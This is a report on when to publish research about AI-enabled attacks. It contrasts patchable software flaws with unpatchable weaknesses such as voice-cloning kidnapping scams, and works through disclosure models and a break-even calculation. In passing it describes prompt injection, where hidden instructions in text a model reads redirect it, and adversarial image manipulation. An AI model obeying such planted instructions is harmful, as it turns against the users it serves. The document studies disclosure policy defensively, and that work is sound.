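# Unpatchable vulnerabilities and the case for disclosing AI attack research

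## What a patch does, and what it means to have none

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a weakness that an attacker could exploit. In computer security, most people have settled on a compromise in which whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker first and the public later, once the maker has had time to repair it. This compromise assumes that a repair is possible. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it easier to exploit weaknesses that no maker can repair, such as people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Researchers who study those attacks have to decide what to publish with no repair to wait for.

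Two attacks show the difference. On 6 November 2026 an anonymous researcher reported a flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that processes XML, a data format common on websites. An attacker who lured someone to a prepared web page could tamper with the browser's memory and perhaps run their own code. Google released a fix three days later, but by then attackers were already using the flaw. According to International Business Times' *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026), Chrome usually downloads updates automatically, and the fix takes effect once the browser restarts. Users could therefore get the fix without ever hearing of the flaw.

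The other attack came by telephone. *Scammers Can Use Your Loved One's Voice to Extort You for Cash* (2026), an article on the conservative American site Townhall, draws on ABC7 News to describe a California woman who answered a call and heard what sounded like her 37-year-old daughter. A caller then said that a drug cartel had kidnapped the daughter, demanded $20,000, and played a recording of the same voice crying. The woman wired $5,400 and went to a meeting place, but nobody came. She then rang her daughter, who was safe at work and knew nothing about it.

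No company can send that woman, or the next person the callers try, an update that makes a cloned voice sound false. Experts offer advice instead. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, Arshad (2026) reports a recommendation from a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion that every family agree on a safe word. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* suggests the simpler step of hanging up and calling the relative back on a known number. Both suggestions are sensible, but each household has to hear the advice, adopt it, and remember it while a child seems to be sobbing on the line.

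### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

In software, the compromise is called coordinated disclosure. A standard description is *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. An earlier Chrome bug from 2026, which attackers also exploited, illustrates the steps.

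A patch starts with a report. On 4 August the researcher Salvatore Gulizia told Google about a bug in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and Google paid him $1,000 for it, according to Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* (2026). The company that receives a report (the vendor) checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is compared with everything else in its queue. If the finder cannot reach the vendor, or if the flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass the report on.

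The next step is to set a publication deadline, which gives the vendor time to build a fix and the finder some assurance that the vendor will not delay indefinitely. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sets the deadline at 60 days after Transluce tells the developer about the flaw, and allows extensions only by agreement with a developer who is making a good-faith effort. Once there is evidence that someone is exploiting a flaw, CERT/CC advises everyone involved to publish whatever advice they have immediately, even if the patch is not finished.

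Meanwhile the vendor writes the patch, a change to the product that removes the weakness and can go to everyone who uses it. Programmers find the faulty code, look for other ways an attacker could reach it, change it, then test and package the change. This takes time, and CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* asks finders to be patient, arguing that a well-tested patch that arrives late is better than a hasty one that causes new problems. Google shipped its fix for Gulizia's bug in early September, about a month after his report.

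A patch comes with an advisory, a public notice of the flaw and the version that fixes it. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) gives each of 26 security fixes a single line, and Google reserves the right to restrict the details until a majority of users have the fix, or for longer if the same bug is in shared code that other projects haven't yet fixed. So even when a flaw can be patched, the vendor announces it without immediately explaining how to exploit it. People who find flaws may publish details sooner. Gulizia's write-up of the cause was already public when Help Net Security covered the fix, while the update was still reaching users.

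The last step is adoption, which is up to the people who run the software. CERT/CC stresses that a patch protects nobody until it is installed. Automatic updates have made adoption nearly effortless for browsers, though Google's roll-outs still take days or weeks. US federal agencies had until 24 November to install the fix for the XML flaw, fifteen days after its release. The time to fix is the delay between disclosure and a fix being in use, and for Chrome it is short. Many of the consequences of having no patch come from this delay growing from weeks to years.

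The arrangement works because a patch removes the weakness altogether. CERT/CC, using definitions from the US Department of Defense, calls this remediation, as distinct from mitigation, which leaves the flaw in place and reduces the damage. Once Google has written a patch, protecting each additional user costs very little. A single party can also issue a patch without asking anyone to change their habits. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) adds that software flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers may well have already come across a given flaw, in which case they learn little from its publication.

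The published details of a software flaw therefore lose most of their value to an attacker within weeks, while programmers can go on learning from them for years. Without a patch, the details do not lose their value to attackers so quickly. In CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*, the case for coordination starts from the observation that knowledge of a flaw can favour attackers when the people who run the affected systems cannot remedy it. How far the balance shifts toward attackers when a fix is slow or partial depends on how many extra attacks publication causes.

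### Degrees of unpatchability

An unpatchable weakness is one that no single party can remove within the time that matters without unacceptable drawbacks. Both conditions are matters of degree, so there is no clean line between patchable and unpatchable weaknesses.

In the extreme case, no fix exists. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote. A biologist who publishes a method for making such a virus cannot count on a vaccine to follow, even if the paper alerts many other researchers.

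More often there is a fix, but it is slow or expensive. Repairing a flaw in a connected household device, or in a small computer inside other equipment, may require new firmware or physically replacing the device. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* is pessimistic about either happening quickly, if at all. Fixes are also harder to adopt when people depend more on the product. In 2004 CERT/CC caused controversy when it advised people to switch browsers because of a flaw in the most popular one. It now asks readers to imagine the same advice about their phone, car or bank, which would work as a fix but which hardly anyone would follow.

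People do not want some weaknesses fixed, because the weaknesses are useful. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss criminals who used artificial speech to pass as a company's chief executive over the telephone. The criminals exploited the habit of treating the sound of a voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. Everyone could drop that habit tomorrow, but then a daughter who really had been in a crash would have to prove her identity before her mother helped her. Most people would reasonably rather keep the habit than have families check identity on every honest call to stop a rare dishonest one.

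The remaining option is a partial fix, such as the safe word, which stops some attacks or protects some targets but not all. A personal question can do the same job without any preparation. TechRadar recounts how in 2024 a Ferrari executive grew suspicious of a caller who was apparently posing as the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and asked him to name a book Vigna had recently recommended. The caller could not answer. But the executive asked because he was already suspicious, and the question does nothing for a target who suspects nothing. CERT/CC regards mitigation as a stopgap until the real fix arrives. Where no real fix is coming, the stopgap is the only protection, and its value depends on how many people adopt it and how soon.

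Transluce already makes this distinction in its policy. It treats a flaw as a security vulnerability, with early notice to the developer and the 60-day limit, only if a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Most flaws in how a model behaves, such as manipulation and deception, fall outside that category. For those, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether silence in the meantime would help or hurt the public.

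Transluce also keeps the option of withholding information hazards, meaning true information that would be risky to spread, such as details that would help someone produce biological or chemical weapons. It is most inclined to withhold when a model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's trained parameters and the developer cannot recall them. The policy dates from August 2026, so it is too early to know how these judgements will work out in practice.

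### Where the weaknesses lie

Weaknesses without a patch turn up in very different places.

- Human judgement and perception. A mother takes a cloned voice for her daughter's.
- The body. A new virus infects people whose immune systems have never met it, and a vaccine, if one is possible, has to reach them one arm at a time.
- The procedures of institutions. A company sends money on the spoken instruction of its chief executive, because that is how the company has always worked.
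- Abilities and weaknesses that a whole class of AI models shares. Someone who makes small, deliberate changes to an image can push an image classifier into naming the wrong object, and the trick works on classifiers from many different developers.
- Physical products already sold. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out the master key of a building from one of its ordinary keys. Shevlane and Dafoe quote his own view that the only complete cure was to replace the master-keyed system.

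These overlap. A cloned voice that persuades a payments clerk exploits both the clerk's hearing and the employer's rules. They are still worth separating because different people have to act in each case, and some can act much faster than others. The employer can change its payment rules with a memo, but nobody can change human hearing that quickly.

The shared weaknesses of AI models are probably the least familiar of these, and before anyone can try to fix them, someone has to work out whom to tell. CERT/CC faced this problem with a notice about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors. All such classifiers are open to the manipulation described above. The method's inventors had not deployed it in anyone's product, and they could not have fixed those products by publishing another paper. The developers who had deployed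 it were the right people to contact, but CERT/CC had no way of knowing who they all were, or even which products contained such a model.

Longpre and Appel describe a similar problem with today's general-purpose systems in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A flaw in one system is often present in others, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed, while spreading word of the flaw endangers every system that hasn't addressed it. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone affected and decide how long to wait before making it public. This would largely solve the problem of whom to tell, but it would not produce a fix where developers have none, as with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads while working. Some shared abilities are not flaws at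 all, such as writing fluent letters, even though they can be used for fraud.

### From an idea to model weights

An attack-relevant result is a research finding, method, tool or model that would help someone cause harm. Shevlane and Dafoe list the forms it can take, ordered roughly from the most work left to the reader to the least: a basic insight, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools.

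Who gains from published attack research depends on the form it takes. Publication does most for people who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have found it themselves. An idea alone, such as that a short recording is enough to copy a voice, mainly helps experts who were already close to it. Code adds little for those experts, who could write it from the paper, but it helps less skilled people a lot. Trained weights matter most to people who could not afford to train the model. Almost anyone can use a finished tool, just as ready-made attack code lets people with very little knowledge break into computers. The form matters for defenders too, since a small, underfunded security team will also find a paper without code harder to use.

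Researchers can release these forms separately. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a language model that generates fake news, to study the threat from such models. They published the research with the code for building the model and its dataset. At first they gave the larger set of weights only to researchers who emailed to ask, and several months later they made the weights public. Holding back the later forms may achieve less than it appears to, though, because the published idea often prompts other people to do the work that makes it easy to apply.

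Defensive work can also help attackers. The Grover team had a detector for machine-written articles. When they used it to filter Grover's output, the articles that got past were harder to detect, unless they trained the detector on many of them. Anyone with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering, which Shevlane and Dafoe count as a reason against making it freely available.

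## When disclosure reduces harm if the fix is slow or partial

Lawyers, political scientists and economists have built formal models of when publishing a weakness makes people safer. The models deal with different attackers, from enemy armies to terrorists to hackers, but nearly all of them rest on the assumption that defenders who learn of a weakness can do something about it. That assumption is reasonable for a flaw in a web browser but not for one that nobody can patch, and dropping it sometimes changes the conclusion.

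### Secrecy and repeated attacks

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, argued in a 2004 article that two slogans about secrecy hold under different conditions. Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, because outsiders who can inspect a system will find its faults and help fix them. Soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. In Swire's model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* outlines, the right choice depends on how much a disclosure will help attackers and how much it will help defenders. In Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog post on the working draft, a security practitioner called the model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks each effect only as high or low, which gives four cases.

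| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Swire argues that disclosure helps defenders by teaching them how to fix a weakness and alerting more of them to it. The open-source case for disclosure therefore assumes that attackers learn little, that the design of the defence improves, and that effective defences spread to other people. The last two assumptions are in doubt when a weakness has no patch.

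Cloned voices fit none of Swire's four boxes well. Swire concludes that secrecy suits a military, which knows who its defenders are and can order them to adopt a defence. He concludes that disclosure suits a situation where users are many and scattered, nobody is in charge, and there is no way to reach only the friendly ones. Families who might get a fake kidnapping call are in the second situation, which favours telling everyone. But there are few effective defences to tell them about beyond the safe word and the call back.

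Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because attackers who can try often and easily, and who tell each other what happened, soon learn what the defender is hiding. Swire (2001) illustrates this in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* with a homeowner who digs a pit in the garden path and covers it with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but the next one, who heard the crash or read about it on the internet, walks around it. According to Shostack + Friends, a later version of Swire's model uses the variable L for the amount an attacker learns from each attack.

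Hackers can probe the same firewall thousands of times, so they learn a lot even if each attempt teaches them little. Telephone scammers should learn quickly too, because every family that pays shows them which script works. Someone planning a single elaborate attack gets no such practice, so secrecy should work for longer against them.

Defenders also learn from attacks. In Swire's example, trespassers test the ground with sticks, so a homeowner strengthens the cover over a pit. The trespassers then roll a heavy object ahead of them, so the homeowner builds a pit that opens only when an infrared detector senses a person. This kind of improvement is a large part of the argument for open source. However, the homeowner can rebuild the pit between attacks, whereas the hearing of people targeted by voice scams stays the same as the callers improve.

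Swire makes an exception for surveillance. A trespasser can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there, so keeping it secret remains useful. A detector for machine-made text or audio is somewhat similar, as long as its owner does not let attackers test their output against it. By this reasoning, a researcher could publish a weakness and still keep the detector's workings secret.

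### When to tell the public what terrorists could use

*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) considers a government deciding whether to release information that might help terrorists. It distinguishes general information from target-specific information. People can analyse general information, such as data on the average load on power lines, to find weaknesses that nobody has noticed yet. Target-specific information, such as the location of a store of hazardous chemicals, is about weaknesses the government already knows.

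Shapiro and Siegel model the release of general information as a race in which the government searches for weak points to defend and terrorists search for weak points to attack. The more information the government releases, the faster both find them. But waiting hurts the terrorists, because operatives in the field cost money and every extra month gives the government time to deal with more weaknesses. If the government searches much faster, the terrorists do best to strike early, and they hit high-value targets less often. If the terrorists search much faster, any release is bad. Between these extremes, the case for release gets stronger as the government's advantage grows. Shapiro and Siegel think this advantage is usually large, because a government can draw on the expertise of a whole society and most terrorist groups do little research.

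The race depends heavily on whether a discovery leads to a defence. In the model, a government can defend any weak point it finds, and since there are only finitely many, a patient enough government defends them all. The terrorists stop searching and attack partly because of this and partly because keeping operatives in the field is expensive. When discoveries do not lead to defences, only the expense remains, so the attackers can search for longer and the government gains little from better analysts.

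Shapiro and Siegel begin their analysis of target-specific information with a single site. Releasing information makes it more likely that terrorists know about the site, and usually makes an attack on it less likely to succeed. The government should release the information if the second effect outweighs the first. This depends heavily on what the terrorists already know. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance that they know about the site, and that release makes it certain. Release then reduces the expected harm only if it cuts the chance of a successful attack by more than a fifth. If there is only a 10% chance that they know, release has to cut the chance of success by more than nine tenths, which few measures short of a patch can do.

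Shapiro and Siegel's own examples follow this pattern. They argue that if airport swabs routinely missed one class of explosives, the government should keep quiet, because terrorists would need a lot of research to find out. They see less to lose in discussing the tank cars of volatile chemicals that passed a few blocks from the US Capitol, because anyone standing by the track could see them. They expect little benefit from openness about the threat of a bomb on board an aircraft, because weight limits leave hardly any way to protect against it.

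This argument uses a broad idea of a fix. Many electrical substations depend on custom-built transformers that take months to replace. Power companies became serious about stockpiling spares only after many published articles had pointed out the danger. Spares do not stop an attack, but they shorten the blackout. Publicity might push a bank to make a similar change by no longer accepting a voice on the telephone as proof of identity.

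### Deadlines need someone who can write the patch

Economists have concentrated on the vendor. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu model a planner, such as CERT/CC, who decides how long a vendor has to prepare a patch before the flaw becomes public. The length of this period affects how quickly the vendor works and how good the patch is. The disclosure policy therefore partly determines how long a fix takes, and a planner can use the deadline to reduce the total cost to society.

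Vendors may need a deadline for a reason Shapiro and Siegel give about chemical plants. A plant's owner pays for repairs after an attack but not for most of the harm to the neighbours, so the owner spends less on protection than would be best for everyone. A deadline makes delay worse for the vendor, but it can only work on someone who can produce the fix. A researcher could give a bank a deadline to fix a careless payment procedure, but nobody could be given a deadline to fix people's habit of trusting a daughter's voice.

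*Security in Open versus Closed Systems* argues that, under reasonable assumptions, making flaws easier or harder to find helps attackers and defenders equally. Any advantage has to come from some asymmetry between them. In ordinary software, the patch is probably the most important asymmetry.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a game in which a vendor releases an update that also reveals the flaw, and users decide whether the protection is worth the trouble of installing the update. Disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker could easily have found an unknown flaw anyway, so the case for it depends partly on how long the flaw would otherwise have stayed secret.

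### A break-even calculation

None of these models gives a number for a slow or partial fix. The calculation below is this report's own illustration, using assumed inputs chosen to show how the factors interact.

Take the harm that attackers would do over some period if the researcher stayed silent, and compare it with the harm if the researcher published:

harm if published ÷ harm if silent = m × [1 − e·c·(1 − t/T)]

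Here m, the attack multiplier, is the factor by which publication multiplies the frequency of attacks. The fix stops a share e of the attacks on any target that uses it, and a share c of targets use it. It arrives t months into a period of T months, so it is in use for a fraction 1 − t/T of the period and prevents a share e·c·(1 − t/T) of attacks overall. The bracket, 1 − e·c·(1 − t/T), is the share of attacks that the fix does not prevent. Publication reduces harm when m times the bracket is below 1, so the break-even multiplier is 1 divided by the bracket.

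| | Software flaw | Social weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks stopped once the fix is in use (e·c) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Time to fix (t) | 1 month | 24 months |
| Period (T) | 36 months | 36 months |
| Bracket | 0.125 | 0.933 |
| Break-even multiplier | 8 | 1.07 |

In the software case, publication could make attacks seven times more frequent and still leave people better off, but in the social case, a rise of just over 7% in attacks cancels the benefit.

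The attack multiplier for software seems to be above 1. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws disclosed directly to the public with attacks on flaws disclosed through a more limited channel. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. The study did not compare either kind of disclosure with silence.

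The social case has a low break-even multiplier because the fix is both slow and partial, and improving only one of these raises it little. If the same weak fix arrived instantly, the multiplier would rise only to 1.25. If the fix stopped 90% of attacks but still took 24 months, it would be 1.43. Only a strong fix that arrives quickly would bring it near 8. The figures of 0.2 and 24 months are placeholders, and the real ones depend on how well warnings work and how fast institutions change.

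The lack of a patch does not by itself make publication harmful, but it reduces how much help to attackers the public can tolerate. Describing a scam that criminals already use widely may have a multiplier of almost exactly 1, in which case even a weak safe-word campaign makes publication worthwhile. Releasing a tool that lets any caller copy a voice from a few seconds of audio would need a much better fix to be worthwhile. If there is no fix at all, the break-even multiplier is exactly 1, and publication can at best do no damage.

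### If attackers would learn it anyway

The calculation so far assumes that a researcher who stays silent keeps the secret for the full 36 months. Often somebody else will find the result. Suppose that attackers would learn it after s months regardless. Under silence, attacks then run at their ordinary rate for s months and at m times that rate afterwards, so the harm from silence is no longer 1 but

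s/T + m × (1 − s/T)

In the social case with an attack multiplier of 3, publishing does 3 × 0.933, or 2.8, times the harm of a secret that lasts. Silence does 3 times that harm if attackers would have known from the first day, and less for every month the secret holds. The two do equal harm at s = 3.6 months, and silence does less if the secret would last longer.

The limit is this short because the fix stops only a fifth of attacks during the final 12 months, which is equivalent to 2.4 months without attacks. A larger multiplier makes silence more valuable while it lasts, and lowers the limit from 3.6 months towards 2.4. A multiplier of 1.5 would raise it to 7.2 months.

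With the software numbers, the result is nearly the opposite. At a multiplier of 3, publishing is better however long the secret would have lasted. Even at 10, which is above break-even, staying silent is better only if the secret would last at least 35 of the 36 months.

Much of the disagreement about publishing attack research is therefore about s. Swire's repeated attacks, Shapiro and Siegel's visible tank cars and the hacker's search effort are all ways to estimate whether attackers already know of a weakness or soon will. For an unpatchable weakness the estimate has to be quite precise, because the difference between two months and six can change whether disclosure reduces harm, and researchers rarely know s that well.

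### Telling only the defenders

Private notice avoids most of this. If the researcher tells only people who can protect the targets, and none of them leaks it, attackers learn nothing and m stays at 1. Harm then falls to the bracket's value, 0.933 in the social case and 0.125 in the software case. No publication with the same fix does better. Coordinated disclosure gets this advantage by keeping the notice private while the vendor writes the patch.

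Private notice works only when there are few enough defenders to warn without alerting attackers. A banking association could warn a few hundred fraud departments, but a warning that reaches every parent with a telephone also reaches the scammers. If the researcher tells only a handful of households, nearly all the others remain unprotected.

Even when there are few defenders, somebody has to work out who they are. Shapiro and Siegel give the example of US-VISIT, a fingerprint system meant to stop known terrorists at the American border. Two outside analysts, using performance data from a government website, found that terrorists could exploit the system by spoiling the quality of their prints. Scanning more fingers when the prints were poor would improve the system even if terrorists knew exactly how it worked. The managers had never thought of terrorists spoiling their prints, so they had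 never sent the data to anyone who might have spotted the problem.

A researcher who has found the weakness is better placed because the affected organisation is usually easier to identify than the unknown expert. But the organisation may not act. After the September 11 attacks, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its description of the attackers that power plants must be able to defeat. It left out some weapons identified as threats in intelligence assessments because the industry thought them too expensive to defend against. Shapiro and Siegel argue that public exposure can create pressure in such cases. In the calculation, private notice holds m at 1 but may lower c. A researcher may reasonably go public after a private warning has failed.

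### What the calculation leaves out

The most important simplification is the assumption that silence brings no fix at all. In reality, once attackers start using a result, victims complain, journalists report the attacks, and defenders begin work. If defenders started on the fix the moment attackers learned the result, and took the same 24 months, silence would only postpone the attacks and the fix. Publishing could then be better only at a multiplier below 1.25, where a fix that stops a fifth of attacks brings them below their original level. At higher multipliers, publishing helps only if defenders would otherwise be slow to notice. With a multiplier of 3, the delay between attackers learning the result and defenders noticing would have to be more than 2.3 times as long as the secret had lasted. At that multiplier, a researcher who expects criminals to find a technique in two months should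 publish if defenders would take about five more months to notice.

The calculation also spreads attacks evenly over the period, but full disclosure brings them forward to when few people have the fix. If all the extra attacks in the software case came in the first month, before anyone had patched, the break-even multiplier, counting attacks over the full three years, would fall from 8 to about 1.9. That is a good reason to have the patch ready before the announcement.

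A partial fix may also move attacks instead of preventing them. Shapiro and Siegel find that strengthening one site can lead terrorists to attack another that the government values more. Similarly, scammers who reach a family with a safe word can call another family. If they do, e·c overstates how much the fix helps the public.

The calculation weighs all harms equally, so an extra attack that empties a pensioner's savings cancels out a prevented attack that would have cost a bank a negligible sum. The people who decide whether to disclose may not weigh harms equally. In Shapiro and Siegel's survey of 186 American homeland security officials, 53% thought a political backlash "very likely" if they released information about a weakness that somebody then attacked. An official is much less likely to be blamed for an attack that disclosure would have prevented.

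Finally, the calculation counts fewer attacks as the only benefit of open science. Shevlane and Dafoe's longer list of factors leaves out other benefits too, such as economic growth, scientific progress and civilian control over research, and they say the result should be only one input to a decision about publishing. Shapiro and Siegel also point to an American law that makes facilities report the hazardous chemicals they store, partly on the principle that people should know about dangers near their homes. Research that narrowly fails the break-even test could still be worth publishing because of such benefits.

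## The case for publishing less when there is no fix

In 2019 and 2020, AI researchers often defended full publication with arguments borrowed from computer security. After OpenAI delayed the release of its text generator GPT-2, other teams published similar models, reasoning that malicious people would build their own anyway and that defenders need to study an attack to stop it. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this reasoning for software flaws but doubt that it suits AI, because many of the things criminals might do with AI have no patch.

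They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make people less safe in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They want researchers to consider partial forms of publication, such as leaving out the code or sharing a tool only with other scientists, but they do not want the field to become secret.

### What defenders gain from a result

On the attackers' side, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. On the defenders' side they list five considerations:

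- whether defenders would have had the knowledge without the publication
- whether they can understand and apply it
- how many more people will work on a solution because of it
- whether an effective solution exists
- how hard or costly it is to spread that solution to everyone who needs it

Publishing can alert defenders only to threats they don't already know about. Software has many hidden flaws, so reporting one is valuable, but a warning adds little when a technology has one obvious misuse, as voice cloning arguably does. The defenders of an online platform are often companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and are more likely than most to think of an attack themselves. A family or a small bank is much less likely to do so, but could do little with a research paper.

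The case for openness also assumes that published attacks draw people into defence. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), a position paper, argues that the field gives less attention to defences than to attacks. It does not ask for fewer attack papers, and it accepts that an emphasis on attacks can be reasonable while researchers still don't understand the main threats. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveys 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Researchers acknowledged in 31 of the papers that their work could be used for harm as well as good, but they took a specific countermeasure in only 8, such as reporting the flaws they found, restricting access, or giving defenders advice tailored to language models. Half of the papers came with source code or prompts, and researchers who released these were no more likely to take a countermeasure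 than those who didn't (15% in both groups). Other people may have built defences later, which the survey would not count.

Shevlane and Dafoe put most weight on whether a solution exists and how much effort it takes to spread. To judge whether one exists, they ask whether the weakness is fundamental to the system or could be removed by a superficial change. They also ask whether defenders can detect an attack, whether detection is enough, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence. Drone attacks on oil facilities show that a well-understood threat can still lack a defence. A drone can aim at many points on the site and approach each from many directions, so the owner cannot simply block its path. Pathogens instead have the advantage of speed. They multiply exponentially, while vaccines must be discovered, tested and manufactured, according to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*'s summary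 of a 2025 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

A solution is easier to spread when one party can impose it. A company can change its website's code for everyone at once. Other solutions need many people to act, and people who readily update their software may refuse to replace their locks or change how they deal with each other. In the break-even calculation, the difficulty of spreading a solution affects how many targets use it and how soon, so even a very good defence has no benefit if nobody adopts it.

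Nuclear engineering is the clearest contrast with software, where a programmer writing a patch needs to know much the same details as the attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that if scientists had openly published their research on enriching uranium in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become more able to destroy each other's cities and hardly more able to protect their own. No adequate defence against a nuclear bomb exists, and people can build the minor protections that do exist, such as bunkers, without knowing how to make a bomb.

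Shevlane and Dafoe qualify the nuclear weapons example in two footnotes. Basic facts about the bomb, such as the size of the explosion and the danger of fallout, help people shelter. The spread of nuclear weapons can also deter attacks, because an attacker becomes vulnerable to retaliation. The first qualification matters more for AI. A bank needs to know that software can copy a customer's voice from a short recording, but it does not need the software itself.

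### Why AI misuse is hard to patch

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that, other things being equal, defenders gain less from a publication about AI than from one about a software flaw. Digital systems are generally the easiest to fix at scale, while physical and social systems are often much harder to change. AI automates activity that normally takes human intelligence, such as talking, writing or playing poker, so it can take a person's place wherever people deal with each other at a distance, including by telephone and email, on social media, and in online banking and stock trading. An attacker who uses it this way may exploit an ordinary way of organising social life rather than faulty code, and that is hard to change because so many people find it useful.

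Their example is a fraud from March 2019. The chief executive of a British energy company took a call from someone he believed to be his boss, the head of the German parent company. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) reports that the caller told him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within an hour. He recognised the slight German accent and the melody of the voice, and paid. The thieves rang again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, then a third time to ask for another payment. By then he was suspicious, because no reimbursement had arrived and the call came from an Austrian number. He rang his real boss, and the impostor called while they were talking, according to a Washington Post report that the NZ Herald carried.

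The evidence that the voice was artificial is thin. Nearly all of it comes from the company's insurer, Euler Hermes. Nobody recorded the call, and investigators had identified no suspects. The insurer's fraud expert, Rüdiger Kirsch, believed the thieves used commercial software, because he had tried one such product on his own voice and thought the copy sounded real. A talented human mimic might have made the call instead. The case would then be weaker evidence about AI, but it would still be an example of people trusting a voice.

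A more serious problem is that this weakness was fairly easy to fix. The executive stopped the second payment by ringing his boss. A company could require that call before every urgent transfer, which would take a few minutes each time. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that the difficulty of patching varies from case to case and claim only that such weaknesses are harder to patch on average.

They also doubt that software for detecting artificial voices would solve the problem. A telephone company might have to monitor its customers' calls, pay for a lot of computation, and interrupt honest conversations with false alarms. If, for illustration, one call in a million used a cloned voice and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of genuine calls, it would flag about 10,000 honest callers for every fraud it caught. Checking only calls that ask for money would improve the ratio, but someone would first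 have to identify those calls.

### The burden of being warned

Some researchers responded to worries about text generators by saying that the field should simply warn society to expect more fake content. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that a warning also burdens people, because living with less trustworthy information takes effort and people who become warier of fakes may also stop believing things that are true. Dishonest people can then dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

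They trace part of the appeal of warnings to the language of computer security, where disclosure lets users "decide for themselves". Someone who learns of a software flaw can install the patch, or stop using the product until there is one. A parent who learns that criminals can copy a child's voice has no comparable choice, and may just become more anxious whenever the phone rings. Telling people about a problem they can do little about does not obviously empower them.

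The 2019 case gives this some support. According to the South China Morning Post's *In AI first, voice-mimicking software used in a major heist*, the executive thought the request "rather strange" but felt he had no choice because the voice was so lifelike. He paid despite already having the doubt that a warning is meant to produce. Saurabh Shintre, a researcher at the security company Symantec, told the Washington Post that thieves create stress so that victims lose the ability to question what they hear.

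But one man's behaviour cannot show how millions of people respond to a warning, and Shevlane and Dafoe do not measure the effect. For the claim about distrust they cite a single article from the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Lyrebird, a company that let anyone copy a voice from a minute of speech, took the opposite view. According to the NZ Herald's copy of the report, it argued that releasing the software widely would get people used to an inevitable technology "so that society can adapt". Because Lyrebird's business was making such software and everyone else had to do the adapting, there is reason to want better evidence than its assurance.

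### True information that does harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gives a broader basis for restraint. He defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or potential spread, of harmful true information. His distinctions between kinds of hazard show why withholding the dangerous details may not be enough.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard can arise without them. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all that a well-prepared team needs, and showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because adversaries must search through countless ways to do harm, and people who discuss their greatest vulnerabilities help them find the effective ones. If Bostrom is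 right, describing even a known scam technique can produce an attack multiplier above 1.

Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A less conspicuous option is to spend less on discovering the information in the first place. The United States, for example, might choose not to push ahead with electromagnetic pulse weapons. It relies unusually heavily on electronics, so such weapons would help its adversaries more than itself.

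Bostrom leaves open whether people should publish less. He says society could decide more deliberately which knowledge to promote or impede, or it could stay committed to free inquiry despite the costs, and that it is not easy to tell which response is better. He suggests that the best reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness may itself be an information hazard, since norms of truthfulness are fragile and convenient exceptions could destroy them.

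Researchers who apply his concept often take a position between these responses. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), for instance, accepts that some research, such as certain work on biological weapons, is too hazardous to do. It does not put AI consciousness research in that category, and recommends being as open as possible while sharing the most sensitive findings only with vetted experts and authorities.

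### From research papers to powerful models

Later writers have applied the argument to AI models themselves. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) credits Shevlane and Dafoe with the tentative view that open release will probably favour attackers as models become more capable, though it adds that the overall balance is hard to predict. Shevlane and Dafoe's own paper says only that publication will do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases.

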